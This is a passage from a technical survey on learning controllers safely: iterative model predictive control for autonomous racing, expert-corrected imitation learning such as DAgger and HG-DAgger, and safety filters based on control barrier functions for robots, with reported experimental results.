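The researchers also tested a car whose maximum acceleration was unknown to the controller. They treated the estimate of this limit and its error as additional state variables. The controller identified the limit within seven runs and again reached the target in 16 steps. The rest of the model was exact, so the test involved much less uncertainty than driving a real car near the limit of its tyres.

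### Refitting the model on the track

In *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control*, Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016) acknowledged that the assumption of an exact model does not hold in racing. They therefore refitted the model from nearby stored data and tested the controller with the refitted model on one corner in a detailed vehicle simulator. The car's time through the corner fell from run to run until it levelled off.

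In the 45th run, the model's prediction of sideways speed one step ahead was off by at most 0.051 metres per second. If that error recurred in the same direction at all ten steps of a plan and added up, the predicted position would be off by about a quarter of a metre. Replanning every 0.1 seconds corrects much of this, but the fastest route ran along the edge of the permitted road, where even a small error could take the car outside it.

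In *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2019) then raced a real one-tenth-scale car on an oval track and an L-shaped one. The first data came from two laps at a constant speed of about 1.2 metres per second. The computer planned 12 steps (1.2 seconds) ahead.

The car's position and heading follow from its velocities by geometry, so only three equations had to come from data. They predict the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turning. For each point along the plan, the computer looked up the 80 stored points with the most similar velocities and fitted a linear model to them by weighted least squares. The weight of a stored point was

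¾ · (1 − r²), where r = (squared distance) / bandwidth,

and zero for r above 1. The car thus had one linear model for a slow corner and another for a fast straight. Data from very different speeds had no influence, so they could not distort the fit as the old data did in the one-dimensional example from the Segway section.

Searching individual stored states was too slow for a moving car, so the researchers let each plan end in any weighted average of 40 stored states, the 20 nearest from each of the last two laps. The computer then found a plan in less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 90 for an earlier version. The controller did not use older laps, so this episodic loop does not aggregate all its data.

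Lap times fell until they settled after 29 laps. By then the car braked before the corners, cut them, and reached a sideways acceleration of nearly 1 g, about the most its tyres could provide. No number of slow laps could have supplied data on how the tyres behave at such accelerations. The paper does not report how often the car crossed the edge of the track, so these results are much better evidence for speed than for safety.

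### What the fitted model does to the proof

With a fitted model, the car does not arrive exactly where the plan predicted. The remaining inputs then lead only to a state near x, and the recorded input may not work from there. There may be no permitted plan at the next step, and the limits may no longer hold. The cost inequality also fails because it depends on the same extended plan.

Averaging stored states causes a separate problem in nonlinear systems. In a linear system, applying the average of two inputs at the average of two states leads to the average of the two next states. This is not true of a car that drag slows by v²/100 metres per second every second, where v is its speed. Holding 10 metres per second takes an acceleration of 1 from the engine, and holding 30 takes 9. At the average speed of 20, the average acceleration of 5 exceeds the drag of 4, so the car speeds up. The proof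 therefore does not hold in general for nonlinear systems, even with an exact model.

The theorem also assumes a fixed starting state, but the car starts each lap at a different speed because it does not stop at the finish line. Discarding old laps does not affect the proof, which needs only the most recent successful run. Each stored state still comes from a lap the car completed, so requiring plans to end near such states remains a sensible precaution.

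### Cars that left the track

In *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing*, Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2023) counted failures when comparing the 2019 method with a version that keeps a physics-based model and fits only that model's error. Each method had ten trials of up to 20 laps at each of two bandwidths, on the same kind of one-tenth-scale car.

With a bandwidth of 10, the value used in 2019, both methods completed every trial. The average time for the 20th lap was 6.69 seconds for the 2019 method and 6.82 seconds for the new one. With a bandwidth of 3, the 2019 method failed in five of the ten trials, and the new method failed in one.

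A narrow bandwidth leaves few data points for the fit, particularly in the early laps, when the car's speed changes most from one lap to the next. With so few points, the fit's small penalty on large coefficients pushes all the coefficients towards zero. If the coefficients describe the whole car, a value of zero means that steering has no effect, but if they describe only the error of the physics-based model, the computer falls back on that model. This works only if the physics-based model is reasonably good.

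Another setting, a penalty on sudden changes of input, limits how far the car departs from its previous laps. Xue and colleagues varied the penalty in a simulation where the physics-based model assumed a friction coefficient of 1.2 but the true value was 0.9.

| Penalty on input changes | 20th lap, whole model fitted | 20th lap, only the error fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.4 s | 6.5 s |
| 0.5 | 6.0 s | 6.2 s |
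| 0.1 | 5.5 s | 5.6 s |
| 0.05 | failed after 6 laps | 5.2 s |
| 0.01 | failed after 4 laps | 5.0 s |

The stored laps were not enough to keep the car on the track when the model was poor and the penalty low. Engineers would have to find a safe setting by trial and error, which is risky on a full-size car. Xue and colleagues ran their version on a full-size racing car, starting from three laps at 10 metres per second. Over ten further laps, the car gradually drove faster through the corners and closer to the edge of the track.

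### Guarantees for an uncertain linear system

The strongest recent theorem is by Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli (2025), in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems*. It allows unknown constant parameters and bounded disturbances, but only for linear systems.

The method keeps a range of possible parameter values and removes those that contradict the data, so the true value always remains in the range. Suppose the next state is θ·u plus a disturbance of at most 0.2. If u = 1 leads to 0.7, θ must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If u = 2 then leads to 1.6, θ must lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

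Each plan is a tube, a region around the predicted path that contains every state the machine could reach. For example, if a disturbance can add 0.2 at each step and feedback halves any existing deviation, the tube extends 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35 to either side, and never more than 0.4. The whole tube must stay within the limits. Uncertainty about the parameters widens the tube, so it narrows as new data reduce that uncertainty.

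Petrenz and colleagues store these predicted tubes with their worst-case costs, whereas the original method stores measured states. A new plan must end with its tube inside a stored tube or a weighted average of several. An old tube remains valid because it already allowed for every parameter value that is still possible. The theorem guarantees that a permitted plan always exists, that the constraints hold in every run, and that the long-run average cost stays below a fixed bound. It does not guarantee that each run costs no more than the one before. Engineers must supply the disturbance bound, the initial parameter range, and a first plan that is safe for every disturbance and parameter value within those limits.

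In a simulation of a damped mass on a spring, the new method had a cost of 140 after 20 runs with 12-step plans, close to the best possible cost of 135. A similar robust method that did not reuse past plans had a cost of 159 with 25-step plans. With only six steps, the new method's cost was 161, so stored tubes could not fully replace planning further ahead.

For nonlinear systems with random disturbances, the best evidence is experimental. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, 2026) simulates many random input sequences at every step and penalises those that leave the track or end outside the region spanned by earlier successful laps. It tries several penalty sizes and uses the plan with the lowest objective value among those that meet the constraints. If no plan meets them, it uses the one with the smallest violation, so the method has no safety guarantee.

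In a racing simulation with noise, Zang and colleagues' car stayed on the track for all 150 laps, while the original LMPC never completed more than five without crashing. They also tested a one-fifth-scale car on grass, using a dynamics model they knew was inexact. Its first lap, at about 2 metres per second, took 52.13 seconds. Its average speed then rose by 75 per cent, and they report that it remained safe. The stored laps improved the safe set and the estimate of the cost to finish, but the researchers did not refit the dynamics model.

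## Driving and walking policies corrected by an expert

The racing car had to learn to take corners faster without an expert to imitate. Often an expert, such as a human driver or a planning program too slow to run on the machine, can already supply the right inputs. Imitation learning trains a policy to choose the same inputs as the expert. It needs no dynamics model, but distribution shift remains a problem.

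In behaviour cloning, engineers record the expert once and fit a policy that predicts the expert's control input from the state. If the policy then lets a car drift towards the kerb, the data contain no examples of how to steer back, because the expert never drifted that far.

### Labels for the states the policy visits

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger to supply such examples. They presented the paper at a conference in 2011.

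1. Let the expert drive, and record each state together with the expert's input.
2. Fit a policy to these pairs.
3. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
4. Ask the expert for the right input in each of these states.
5. Add the new pairs to all earlier ones, refit the policy and return to step 3.
6. After the last round, test the policies from all rounds and keep the best.

The expert's answers in step 4 are used only as labels, since the machine has already applied the policy's own inputs. When the car drifts towards the kerb under the first policy, the expert labels those states with the steering that would bring it back, and the next policy can learn that correction.

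### How errors add up

Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The cloned policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10, out of a maximum total cost of 100.

The extra cost can be that high. An average mistake probability of 0.001 per step over 100 steps allows a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one later. If that mistake takes the machine into unfamiliar states where every step costs 1, the expected extra cost is 0.1 · 100 = 10.

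For DAgger, ε is the rate of disagreement in the states that the policy itself visits, so a run of 100 steps contains 0.1 disagreements on average. The cost of each one depends on whether the expert could recover from it. Let u be the most that a single wrong input can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most

u · T · ε.

If the expert can return the car to normal driving within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound is 0.5. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles this bound to 1, while the bound for cloning quadruples to 40. But if one wrong input can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

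To prove the bound, Ross and colleagues let the policy drive for the first part of a run and the expert for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single input, which adds at most u to the cost, and only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end takes T such changes.

As with the helicopter bounds, assuming the same error for both methods favors the iterative one, whose bound also includes a regret term. In theory, keeping that term's contribution to the total cost below a constant takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to u · T, or to (u · T)² if each round records only a few runs. With u = 5 and T = 100, these are about 500 and 250,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Ross and colleagues ran only 20 rounds in their experiments.

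### Why more demonstrations did not help

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell compared DAgger with behavioral cloning in two video games, using equal amounts of data. In *Super Tux Kart*, a human expert supplied the steering on a track that floats in space. A linear policy set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. More laps by the expert did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after 15.

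The expert in *Super Mario Bros.* was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often left Mario stuck right in front of one. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too. The expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to get free.

These results show that the source of the data mattered more than the amount. They do not address safety during learning, because failures in a game do no damage, and the game put the kart back in the middle of the track whenever it fell.

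### Sharing control with the expert

On a real road, DAgger would let a partly trained policy drive the car while the expert only supplied labels. The labels would also be worse because the expert's steering would have no effect. Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that people cannot drive well without feedback from the car, which they lack in this situation.

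Ross and colleagues already had the expert and the policy share control. At each step, the expert acts with probability β and the policy acts otherwise, and β falls from round to round. When β was halved each round, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the expert had control only in the first round. Reducing β by a tenth each round made learning clearly slower.

Random mixing gives weak protection because the expert's chance of acting doesn't depend on how dangerous the situation is. If β is 0.25, the policy acts in three steps out of four on average, whether the road is empty or the car is heading for a wall. The theorem also requires the average β to approach zero, so the expert's protection has to disappear as training continues.

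Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger replaced the coin toss with a learned risk predictor, a small neural network that takes its input from inside the driving network. The predictor estimates whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert takes over. Only these flagged states enter the dataset, so the expert does not have to label the others.

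SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert. The policy received only the image from a front camera, while the expert also knew the distances to other cars. After initial training on the expert's driving, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples in three rounds. Ordinary DAgger recorded up to 390,000 examples per round and kept a random sample the same size as SafeDAgger's. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy drove perfectly on three new tracks without help, and it had improved much faster than the DAgger policy. Both policies received the same number of examples, so selecting the difficult states helped.

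Even before the first round of corrections, the cloned policy also drove perfectly when the predictor could hand control to the expert, who drove 7 per cent of the time on an empty road and 11 per cent in traffic. But the predictor estimates similarity to the expert, not danger. If it wrongly predicts that the policy's steering matches the expert's, the expert neither takes over nor labels the state, so the new data contain nothing that directly corrects the error.

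In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) argue that a fixed limit on the difference between the policy's and the expert's steering is too strict far from danger and too lax close to it. Their method therefore also estimates how certain the policy is. It queries the policy's neural network many times, each time with some units randomly disabled (dropout). The policy drives only if enough of the predictions are close to the expert's input. Suppose the expert would steer at 0, while half of the predictions are −0.5 and the other half 0.5. Their average matches the expert's input, but none lies within 0.3 of it, so the expert keeps control.

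On a simulated running robot with noisy sensors, the policy and the expert together earned about as much reward under this rule as the expert did alone. Random mixing and a simple limit on the difference both earned less, though the policies learned about equally fast under all three rules. Menda and colleagues measured safety by reward and did not report a separate count of falls. Their rule also requires the expert's input at every step, which is easy for a computer program but tiring for a person.

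The same three researchers followed this in 2018 with EnsembleDAgger, which estimates uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues note in *HG-DAgger* that EnsembleDAgger did not include a method for choosing how much disagreement to allow.

### A human who takes the wheel

Kelly and colleagues let the policy drive until a human sees it getting into trouble, takes control and steers the car back to a safe position. Only the human's inputs during these recoveries enter the dataset, so the human always feels the effect of the steering while supplying labels. The researchers acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for tasks in which a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

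The test task was to weave between stationary cars spaced about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 expert labels. Each method then received 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds, except that HG-DAgger used fewer in the last round because its policy needed so little correction.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the policy took more control, because the car responded to the human's steering less often. They also tested the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles, while a safety driver monitored the vehicle.

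| Training method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37 per cent chance of driving a kilometre without a collision, so the test cannot show that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues regard these results only as a reason for further road tests. The cloned policy's six road departures are better evidence that corrections help, especially since the extra labels for cloning came from the same expert.

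HG-DAgger also produces a warning signal. Its policy is an ensemble of networks, and the system records how much they disagree whenever the human takes over. The average disagreement over the last quarter of these takeovers becomes the threshold, which gives engineers a way to set the limit that EnsembleDAgger left unspecified. In simulation, runs that started in states above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as runs that started below it.

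### A four-legged robot with a planner as its expert

A walking robot falls too quickly for a person to correct it in this way. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (Pua and Khadiv, 2024) therefore used a model-predictive controller as the expert for a simulated four-legged robot. The aim was to train a neural network that could replace the controller, which needs a lot of computation to plan the robot's motion 20 times a second.

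LocoSafeDAgger uses fixed limits to determine when the expert takes over. The expert takes control for about two seconds if the robot's body drops below 15 centimetres or tilts by more than 25 degrees, or if a leg joint is outside its permitted range. The method adds to the dataset only what the expert does during these interventions and during one second of expert control at the end of each run.

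LocoDAgger, included for comparison, adapts ordinary DAgger to the robot and shares control at random. After each run, it restarts the expert from randomly chosen states along the recorded path, which is easy in a simulator but would be very hard with a real robot in mid-stride. The failure rate in the table is for the version that halved the expert's share of control in every round.

| | LocoSafeDAgger | LocoDAgger |
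|---|---|---|
| Initial data points from the expert | 112,000 | 112,000 |
| Rounds | 10 | 10 |
| Runs per round | 40, of 10 seconds each | 10, of 5 seconds each |
| Expert's share of control | about 10% | falls from 100% |
| Failed training runs | below 5% after the first round | above 5% after the second round |

LocoSafeDAgger clearly had the lower failure rate, but it also made four times as many runs per round. At a rate of 5 per cent, LocoSafeDAgger would have two failures per round and LocoDAgger would have one every two rounds. A LocoDAgger run counted as a failure if the robot fell under the policy or the expert's calculation broke down, whereas a LocoSafeDAgger run counted as a failure only if the calculation broke down. Even a few falls could be expensive on a real robot.

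Pua and Khadiv also trained cloned policies on up to 736,000 data points. At equal dataset sizes, cloning and LocoSafeDAgger performed about equally well, and both levelled off with the robot walking successfully in just under 90 per cent of test runs. The cloned policies followed the desired speed slightly better, but the policies trained with corrections withstood harder pushes. Cloning probably did well partly because the expert's own runs started from randomly disturbed postures, so its demonstrations already included recoveries.

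### Why the last policy may be the worst

As with the helicopter scheme, DAgger's guarantee need not hold for the last policy, although engineers often use that policy to avoid testing every one. This has worked well in several experiments, but *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that the last policy can get worse with every round in value aggregation, a generalisation of DAgger that accounts for how much each departure from the expert hurts performance.

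In one example, a machine starts in state 0 and takes two steps, and the policy applies the same input x at both. The first input moves the machine to state θ · x. The expert's second input would equal that state, so the loss is the squared difference between the expert's input and the policy's, (θ · x − x)². The best policy is x = 0, which has zero loss.

Suppose θ is 10 and the first policy uses x = 1. The machine reaches state 10, the expert's label there is 10, and the next policy uses x = 10. This takes the machine to state 100, where the label is 100. The least-squares fit to both labels is their average, so the third policy uses x = 55. In general, each new x is θ times the average of all earlier values of x.

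| Policy | x when θ = 10 | x when θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 55 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 220 | 0.31 |

With θ = 10, each policy fits the labels collected so far as well as possible but moves the machine to a state that requires a much larger input. The first policy remains the best of the sequence.

In general, θ measures how strongly a change of policy affects the next fitting problem, relative to how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. If θ is below 1, the policies converge, and after N rounds the bound on the last policy's excess cost is proportional to N^(2θ − 2). For θ = 0.5 this is 1/N, but for θ = 0.9 N must grow 32-fold to halve the bound. If θ is above 1, the sequence can diverge. Like the helicopter theorem, this one does not automatically cover neural networks.

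Keeping the expert partly in control can restore convergence, but in long runs the theorem requires the expert to act almost all the time. With θ = 2 and 100 steps, the expert would have to act with a probability of more than (1/2)^(1/100), or 99.3 per cent, at every step. Adding a penalty for departing from the expert in the expert's own demonstrations is more practical. The penalty's weight must exceed θ − 1, so with θ = 2 the demonstrations must count for more than the data from the learned policies. This is close to the even balance that Ross and Bagnell recommended for the helicopter for a different reason.

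### Whether cloning is enough

All these methods take up the expert's time during training, and some researchers doubt that this is always necessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that under certain conditions the loss from behavior cloning need not grow with the square of the run length.

The analysis considers the chance that a run contains any disagreement between the cloned policy and the expert, rather than the error rate per step. The policy and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so this chance is the same whichever of them is driving. A run without a disagreement earns the same reward as the expert's, and a disagreement lowers the reward by at most R, the range of possible total rewards. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the chance of a disagreement. If that chance is 1 per cent and total rewards range from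 0 to 100, the expected loss is at most 1.

Foster and colleagues prove that this chance falls in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, regardless of their length, if engineers fit the policy by maximising the probability it gives to the expert's inputs. When every step carries a reward, R and the loss both grow in proportion to the run length. They also prove that no method, even one that can consult the expert during training, can improve on this result for every such policy class.

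For this result, the policy class must contain the expert's policy, and the policy must use the same parameters at every step so that the amount to learn does not grow with the length of the run. The 1/n rate also requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. If the expert acts partly at random, the guaranteed rate is only 1/√n.

The driving experiments probably did not meet the first condition, since the experts in Zhang and Cho's work and in Kelly and colleagues' had information that the policy lacked. If no policy in the class can match the expert, the loss can again grow with the square of the run length. Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which corrections save an arbitrarily large amount of data. In one, the expert's first move is very complicated, but the second move can easily repair a mistake in it. Cloning has to learn the complicated move, while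 DAgger only has to learn the repair.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) object in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the argument fails for a deterministic expert whose inputs are continuous. A policy can exactly match an expert who chooses between left and right, but if the expert steers at 0.3127, the policy may steer at 0.3131. Some tiny disagreement like this will occur in practically every run, so the chance of a disagreement is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

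They prove that such small errors can grow exponentially with the run length. Their theorem covers a family of systems in which disturbances die out quickly, both under the expert and without any input. For any method that learns a smooth deterministic policy from demonstrations alone, the error after T steps on at least one of these systems is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

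A one-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let

x[t+1] = 0.5·x[t] + b·u[t],

where b is either 1 or −1. The expert applies u = −x if b is 1 and u = x if b is −1, so the next state is −0.5x in both cases. Demonstrations that stay at x = 0 reveal neither b nor the expert's rule. A policy that uses the wrong rule makes the next state 1.5x, and an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in 17 steps. In this example a policy could avoid the danger by always applying zero. Simchowitz and colleagues construct systems with more dimensions in which doing so would contradict the demonstrations.

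In the example, asking the expert about a single state away from zero would resolve the ambiguity, and DAgger collects such labels. More complex policies can also help. In simulations of one such system, a diffusion policy, which generates its inputs by gradually removing random noise, had smaller errors than an ordinary neural network. Errors shrank further when the policy committed to four or eight inputs at a time without reacting to the state in between. Even so, applying no input eventually worked better than all the learned policies. If the machine itself is unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no policy learned only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

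Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for a simulated two-legged walker with continuous inputs. Unlike in the worst case, its loss relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the run. However, they gave the cloned policy the same network structure as the expert, which guaranteed that the learner could represent the expert's policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works well when the expert keeps the machine stable and the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the usual path. This fits the results of Pua and Khadiv, who covered such a range by disturbing the starting postures, without putting an unfinished policy in control. But engineers must choose the disturbances in advance, and in the push tests the cloned policy still did worse than the policies trained with corrections.

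## Safety filters and robot policies trained without repeated rollouts

Even with human corrections, rollouts require an unfinished policy to drive the machine. Some researchers avoid this by training on a fixed dataset. They must then keep the machine near the states in the data, or expand the dataset in advance to cover the states the machine will reach. A safety filter makes both harder because it also causes distribution shift.

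### How a filter leaves its training data

Suppose all recorded runs of a robot pass an obstacle on the left, and engineers fit a barrier function h to these recordings. In a new run, the robot approaches slightly right of centre. The safety filter applies the input closest to the proposed one that meets its condition, which pushes the robot further right, where h is unreliable because there are no recordings. The robot may stop or turn back unnecessarily if h is too low there, and the filter can approve an input that causes a collision if h is too high.

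*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes the usual fix, which is to train the filter in episodes. Engineers run the machine with the current filter, label the new states as safe or unsafe, retrain the filter, and repeat until the filter stops changing. The training states then match those that occur in use, so standard statistical bounds can limit the filter's error rate. Tabbara and Sibai avoid this loop because new runs are expensive and a half-trained filter may let the machine crash. Their conservative control barrier functions instead give lower safety scores to states unlike those in the training data, so that the filter steers the machine back towards states the data covers.

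### Lower scores for unfamiliar states

The method needs recordings of safe and unsafe runs, with a label for each state. The computer first fits a dynamics model to them, a case of one-shot identification. It then trains a neural network for h by minimising a sum of penalties. The network incurs a penalty when

- h is too low in a recorded safe state or too high in a recorded unsafe one,
- a recorded input that led to a safe state fails the barrier condition on dh/dt,
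- a recorded input that led to an unsafe state passes this condition,
- h changes sharply between successive recorded states.

Some of the experiments leave out one or two of these penalties. The new part is a conservative term. At each recorded safe state, the computer draws random inputs v and uses the dynamics model to predict the state x_v that each would lead to. It then adds

τ · ln(sum of e^(h(x_v)/τ)) − h(x_next),

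where x_next is the state that actually followed in the recording. The first part is a soft maximum, a smooth stand-in for the highest score among the predicted states. Training therefore lowers the highest scores most. With τ = 0.7, a state that scores 0.7 more than another gets pushed down about 2.7 times as hard.

Some random inputs lead to states that the recordings show to be safe. The first penalty raises the scores of those states again, so mainly the unfamiliar states end up with low scores.

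The network could also reduce the conservative term by raising h(x_next), which would make familiar states look safer than they are. Tabbara and Sibai therefore hold h(x_next) fixed when they calculate updates to the network. In a navigation task with camera images, the robot collided in an average of 46.7 per cent of runs without this step and 1.3 per cent with it.

### Results against other filters

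All four experiments took place in simulation. In the simplest, a robot had to pass a round obstacle, and its safety filter received the robot's exact position. An ordinary neural barrier function, trained without the conservative term, prevented every collision. Adding the term made no difference, probably because the 2,000 recorded runs covered the small space well.

The conservative term helped in harder tasks. In one, the filter received only an overhead image of the same scene. In another, a simulated swimming robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The comparison included iDBF, a 2023 method that labels a state as unsafe if only inputs that are improbable in the recordings lead to it. The image results below are for a controller cloned from the recordings, and the swimmer results are averages over five controllers.

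| Filter | Image task: reached goal | Image task: collided | Swimmer: cost | Swimmer: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 36% | 1.49 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary neural barrier function | 68% | 6% | 2.34 | 0.26 |
| iDBF | 96% | 14% | 5.10 | 0.39 |
| Conservative barrier function | 86% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.30 |

For the swimmer, two of the three filters were worse than no filter. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that the ordinary filter failed because it caused a larger distribution shift in this task. The conservative filter more than halved the cost with little loss of reward.

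A cost of 1 corresponds to 20 time steps above the speed limit, so even the conservative filter allowed about 12 such steps per run. With one of the five controllers, the filter's cost was 1.40. In the image task, each combination had 50 test runs, and no collisions in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 per cent.

Tabbara and Sibai also tested a cruder precaution, labelling every state reached by a random input as unsafe even when it lay close to a recorded safe state. The swimmer's average cost rose to between 6.6 and 6.9, depending on network size. Neighbouring states had contradictory labels, and the network could not fit a sensible boundary between them.

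The researchers trained the filters only on fixed data, but they also selected the best settings and training checkpoint for each one. They probably judged these by test runs, in which case the method still relied on some rollouts. On a real machine, these runs would carry the risk that the method aims to avoid.

### A filter that confuses the policy

Even a correct filter can make a robot fail at its task by moving it into states that the policy's training didn't cover. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, using diffusion policies for a simulated robot arm. The policies had learned three tasks from 200 human demonstrations each, and the researchers added a ball that moved across the table. Without a filter, the arm completed 70 per cent of runs on average but was not safe. With a filter based on control barrier functions,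 it completed 4 per cent.

Römer and colleagues replaced this filter with one that only brakes. The arm follows the path the policy chose, and the filter checks that the arm can always stop before a moving object could reach it. The policy receives images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs. Average success returned to about 70 per cent in simulation. On a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person's hand, the success rate was 80 per cent with the braking filter and 43 per cent with the barrier filter.

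When a stationary object blocks the path, the arm has to go around it, because an arm that only brakes would wait forever. The policy must then be able to continue from wherever the detour ends.

### Demonstrations along several paths

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) prepared policies for such detours by changing the demonstrations. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The researchers adapted two existing VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge into a basket and close a drawer with a real robot arm.

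For each task, a person recorded 50 ordinary demonstrations by controlling the arm remotely. Huang and colleagues then compared three ways of adding another 150.

- Ordinary: the arm takes the direct path, and any obstacles stand out of the way.
- Diverse: the arm completes the task along curved paths or paths shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way.
- Avoidance: an obstacle blocks the direct path, and the arm passes above it, to the left or to the right.

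They justify the extra variety with a short argument about the L1 distance from the helicopter section. Let β be the share of new demonstrations in the dataset. The distance between the states in the combined data and the states that the filtered policy visits is then at most

(1 − β) · (distance for ordinary data) + β · (distance for new data).

Here β is 150/200 = 0.75. If the two distances were 1.6 and 0.8, the combined data would be at a distance of at most 1.0. New demonstrations therefore help if they are closer than the ordinary ones to the states the filter causes. Engineers can't verify this without running the filtered policy. The argument also assumes that the visited states are fixed, but new training data change the policy and so change the states it visits.

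In every test, an obstacle blocked the direct path. The filter estimated the obstacle's shape from a camera that also measures depth, and kept the gripper away from the obstacle. Each entry in the table is the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task without a collision.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
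| Ordinary | off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | on | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Diverse | on | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance | on | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 80 runs, though it often completed the task anyway. With the filter, it had no collisions in 240 runs. For π0.5, the filter reduced task completion from 30 to 5 per cent with the sponge and from 45 to 5 per cent with the drawer. GR00T's completion rate fell less, and did not fall at all with the sponge.

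With varied demonstrations, π0.5 went from one success in 20 runs to at least 13, a gain too large to be chance. The ranking of the two new kinds of demonstration is less certain, because 20 runs are too few to distinguish a 65 per cent success rate from 75 per cent.

Varied paths also worked better than additional ordinary data. With only 50 additional demonstrations, π0.5 completed the sponge task in 50 per cent of runs after diverse training and in 60 per cent after avoidance training. Both new datasets outperformed the ordinary one by at least 20 percentage points when the obstacle had an unfamiliar size, type or position.

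The filter was still necessary after training on the demonstrations. When the researchers switched it off in the sponge task, the share of π0.5's runs without a collision fell from 100 to 80 per cent after diverse training and to 65 per cent after avoidance training. With unfamiliar obstacles, it fell to 50 and 35 per cent respectively.

### What happens when the filter is removed

Distribution shift also occurs in the opposite direction, when a policy learns behind a filter and then must work without one. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trained policies by reinforcement learning to steer a simulated robot between obstacles. Unlike the two methods above, it uses many rollouts, but all in a simulator. The researchers tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

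| Safety measures in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | markedly lower |
| Barrier reward | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained only with a filter performed well with the filter but much worse without it. To see how this can happen, suppose the robot is 0.5 metres from an obstacle, and the filter limits its approach speed to twice that distance per second, or 1 metre per second. Whether the policy proposes 1, 2 or 3 metres per second, the robot moves at 1 metre per second and earns the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour the safe proposal, and the data contain no collisions. Without the filter, the robot moves at 3 metres per second if the policy proposes it.

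The remedy of Yang and colleagues is to keep the filter during training and add a barrier reward. One part of the reward grows with the margin by which a proposal satisfies the barrier condition. The other is

e^(−(proposed − filtered)²/σ²) − 1,

which is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as its correction grows. With their σ of 0.5, a proposal of 3 metres per second in the example scores almost −1, while a proposal of 1.2 scores −0.15. The policy can now distinguish between proposals that the filter would turn into the same movement.

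The reward accounts for most of the policy's success without a filter. Training with the reward alone led to 91.9 per cent success, compared with 92.7 per cent when the filter was also used in training, a difference that could be due to chance. The training filter sped up learning and prevented collisions during training. Its benefit to the final policy was clearer when random disturbances affected the robot's movement, with 91.7 per cent success against 87.6 per cent for the reward alone. Removing the filter from the policy trained with both measures still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

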